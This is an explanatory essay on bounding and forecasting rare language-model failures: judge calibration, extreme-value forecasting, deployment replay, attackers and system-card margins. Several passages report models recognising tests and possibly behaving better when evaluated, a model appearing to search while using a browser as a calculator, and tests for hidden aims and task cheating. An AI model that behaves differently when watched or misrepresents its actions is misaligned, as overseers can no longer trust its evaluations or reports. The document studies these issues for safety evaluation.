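If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and never raises a false alarm, the limit for 10,000 prompts without a flag rises from 0.092% to 0.115%. False alarms cause more trouble when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000 will flag about ten of the 10,000 answers even if none is harmful, and people must then check them.

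The developers also have to estimate q₁ and q₀. To show at δ = 0.0001 that a judge catches at least 80% of failures, they would need to test it on 42 known failures, and it would have to catch them all. Those failures have to resemble the new model's failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* warns that corrections become unstable with small calibration sets. If the answers used for calibration differ from those in the test, the correction can be biased in a way the paper's own diagnostics would not detect.

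### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a small test doesn't contain. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They use the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced no failure in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and this is extra information that a simple count of failures ignores. The method has four steps:

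1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test, for instance from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relationship between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

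The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line.

Suppose that the top 1% of 1,000 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 100,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 2%, and the worst of a billion about 29%. These forecasts are sensitive to the few highest values. If the threshold for the top 0.1% were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 2% to 0.6%.

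Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. A language model generated the requests. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, straight-line method | Typical error, bell curve |
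|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one failure in n queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The table converts average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors. The forecasts in the second row used 1,000 queries and covered up to 500,000. Individual forecasts were often more accurate than these averages, which are high because some forecasts missed by several orders of magnitude. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

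A more realistic experiment repeatedly sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking, where its average error was five percentage points.

These forecasts have no δ. Across the main experiments, the straight-line method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, so its forecasts would have failed that often as upper limits. Multiplying each forecast by ten would have covered at least 86% of cases in the experiment with 900 queries, but that still leaves a δ of up to 0.14, which applies only to queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with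 Proper Evaluation (2026)* proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety better than penalising both equally.

To make the measurements with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a modified model that fails more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. On their benchmarks, this matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably (2026)* applies the forecasting method to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and trains them so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. For the training, it splits each set of tasks at random into a small part for fitting and a large part that stands in for deployment, so both parts come from the same source.

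### Which prompts count?

The runway aid has an operational design domain, but a general-purpose chatbot has no agreed population of prompts, so its failure rate has no meaning until the developers choose one. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed procedure and estimate the probability of a severe failure in stages. For example, if a tenth of prompts exceed a mild level of severity, a tenth of those exceed a higher level and a tenth of those exceed the highest, the probability is one in 1,000. They tested twelve models for failures such as extremely long answers, using as few as 200 queries per estimate. But the results varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues call them "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the failures occur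 in use.

A developer with an existing product can use real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after a randomly chosen user message and let the new model write the next answer. An automated judge then counts the failures. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of failure before looking at the results from real use.

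Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A sampling margin would have fallen well short of covering this error, since even two cases in a sample of 100,000 would give an upper limit of only 14 per 100,000 at δ = 0.0001. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size "limit the reliance one can place on our pipeline".

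Most of the large errors were traced to differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This gives developers some evidence about the factor Γ in a density-ratio bound, at least between one release and the next. It doesn't cover a new product or a new group of users, and the data excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Failure rates often varied more within the life of one model than between successive models.

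The previous model's failure rates were a strong baseline for predicting the new model's. Replaying conversations gave a closer prediction for only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and its average score was no better. But it was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half.

Outside researchers can't access private conversations, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its own models. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

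### Users who search for failures

A bound on the average over random prompts offers little protection against a user who looks for the prompts on which the model fails. Such a user may find a prompt that makes up one in a billion of normal traffic and send it thousands of times. The density ratio is then so large that the bound on p_op is useless. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries have the same distribution, and note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

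The developers could count attackers instead of prompts. If 100 independent testers each have a day to cause a certain failure and none succeeds, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 8.8% at δ = 0.0001. This bound applies to people like the testers who have a day to spend. It doesn't cover attackers with more skill or time, and if one attacker publishes a method, later attempts can succeed together.

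### Long tasks with few runs

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. These steps are as dependent as the overlapping windows of a single landing approach, so the safe choice is to count each run as one observation, which leaves very few observations. Bowyer and colleagues mention one benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions and another of 15 mathematics problems. Fifty independent runs without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of 17% at δ = 0.0001, or 5.8% at 95% confidence. If the tasks come from only a few software projects, even these limits may be too low.

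Replaying real work can supply more runs, but an agent's actions depend on files and services that may have changed since. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore use a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave a third model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses. Random guessing would give 50%. This result makes large tests of agents more plausible, although a simulation that looks real need not produce failures as often as real use does.

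### Models that can recognise a test

All these methods assume that the model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same prompt in use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* looked for this ability in the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple linear classifier given one random test prompt and one random real prompt could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

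Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in common tests with its behaviour in real use. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation was a test, and searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was reasoning about how it would be assessed.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
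|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden aims | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copies classified at least 98.9% of conversations from every conventional test as tests. The total-variation distance between two sets of conversations is at least the difference in how often any classifier labels them as tests, so the distance between these tests and real use must be at least about 93 percentage points. The corresponding limit on p_op is above 93%, whatever the model's score. Replayed conversations do far better on this measure, but the small difference between 5.4% and 5.1% doesn't prove that they match real use, since another classifier might separate them.

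A test can be recognisable without being misleading. The copies mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions, and a model may answer an exam question the same way wherever it appears. The bound fails if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. According to OpenAI, awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. More test prompts of the same kind would not have solved this problem, because they reduce only ε.

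### Margins in developers' own documents

Developers publish safety results in *system cards*, which accompany new models. OpenAI's cards include Challenging Prompts, a test of real prompts that led earlier models to fail. For hateful content, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of these prompts. Williams and colleagues found the same kind of failure in 0.039% of answers in real use. A higher rate is expected on the test because OpenAI selected the prompts for their difficulty, so the score is not an estimate of p_op.

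The test can also miss changes in the other direction. For extremist content, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all gave no unsafe answers on the test, but the rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Subtracting a sampling margin from a limit on the test score would not give a safety margin for real use.

The study of GPT-5.4 contains one figure with a stated confidence level. With about 700,000 answers from real use, Williams and colleagues calculated that they would detect any new type of misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.00286% of answers. The calculation has 95% confidence, allows for up to ten new types, and assumes that the audit finds every type that appears at least ten times in the sample. In a billion answers, a type of failure just below this detection limit would still occur about 28,600 times. Williams and colleagues say that their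 forecasts can inform the decision to release a model, but they set no permitted failure rate from which to subtract a margin.

Under the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, developers who sign it should decide in advance which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for gaps in their evaluations and the possibility that users get around the safeguards. This margin resembles the shift allowance Δ more than ε, and the code doesn't specify its size or a confidence level.

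A developer could easily add a numerical margin to a threshold that is a score. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 12 of 40, or 30%. If the tasks are independent, the exact binomial upper limit on its success rate is about 44% at 95% confidence, which is below the threshold, but about 60% at δ = 0.0001, which is above it. The margin would still not cover the chance that someone else gets better performance from the model than the testers did.
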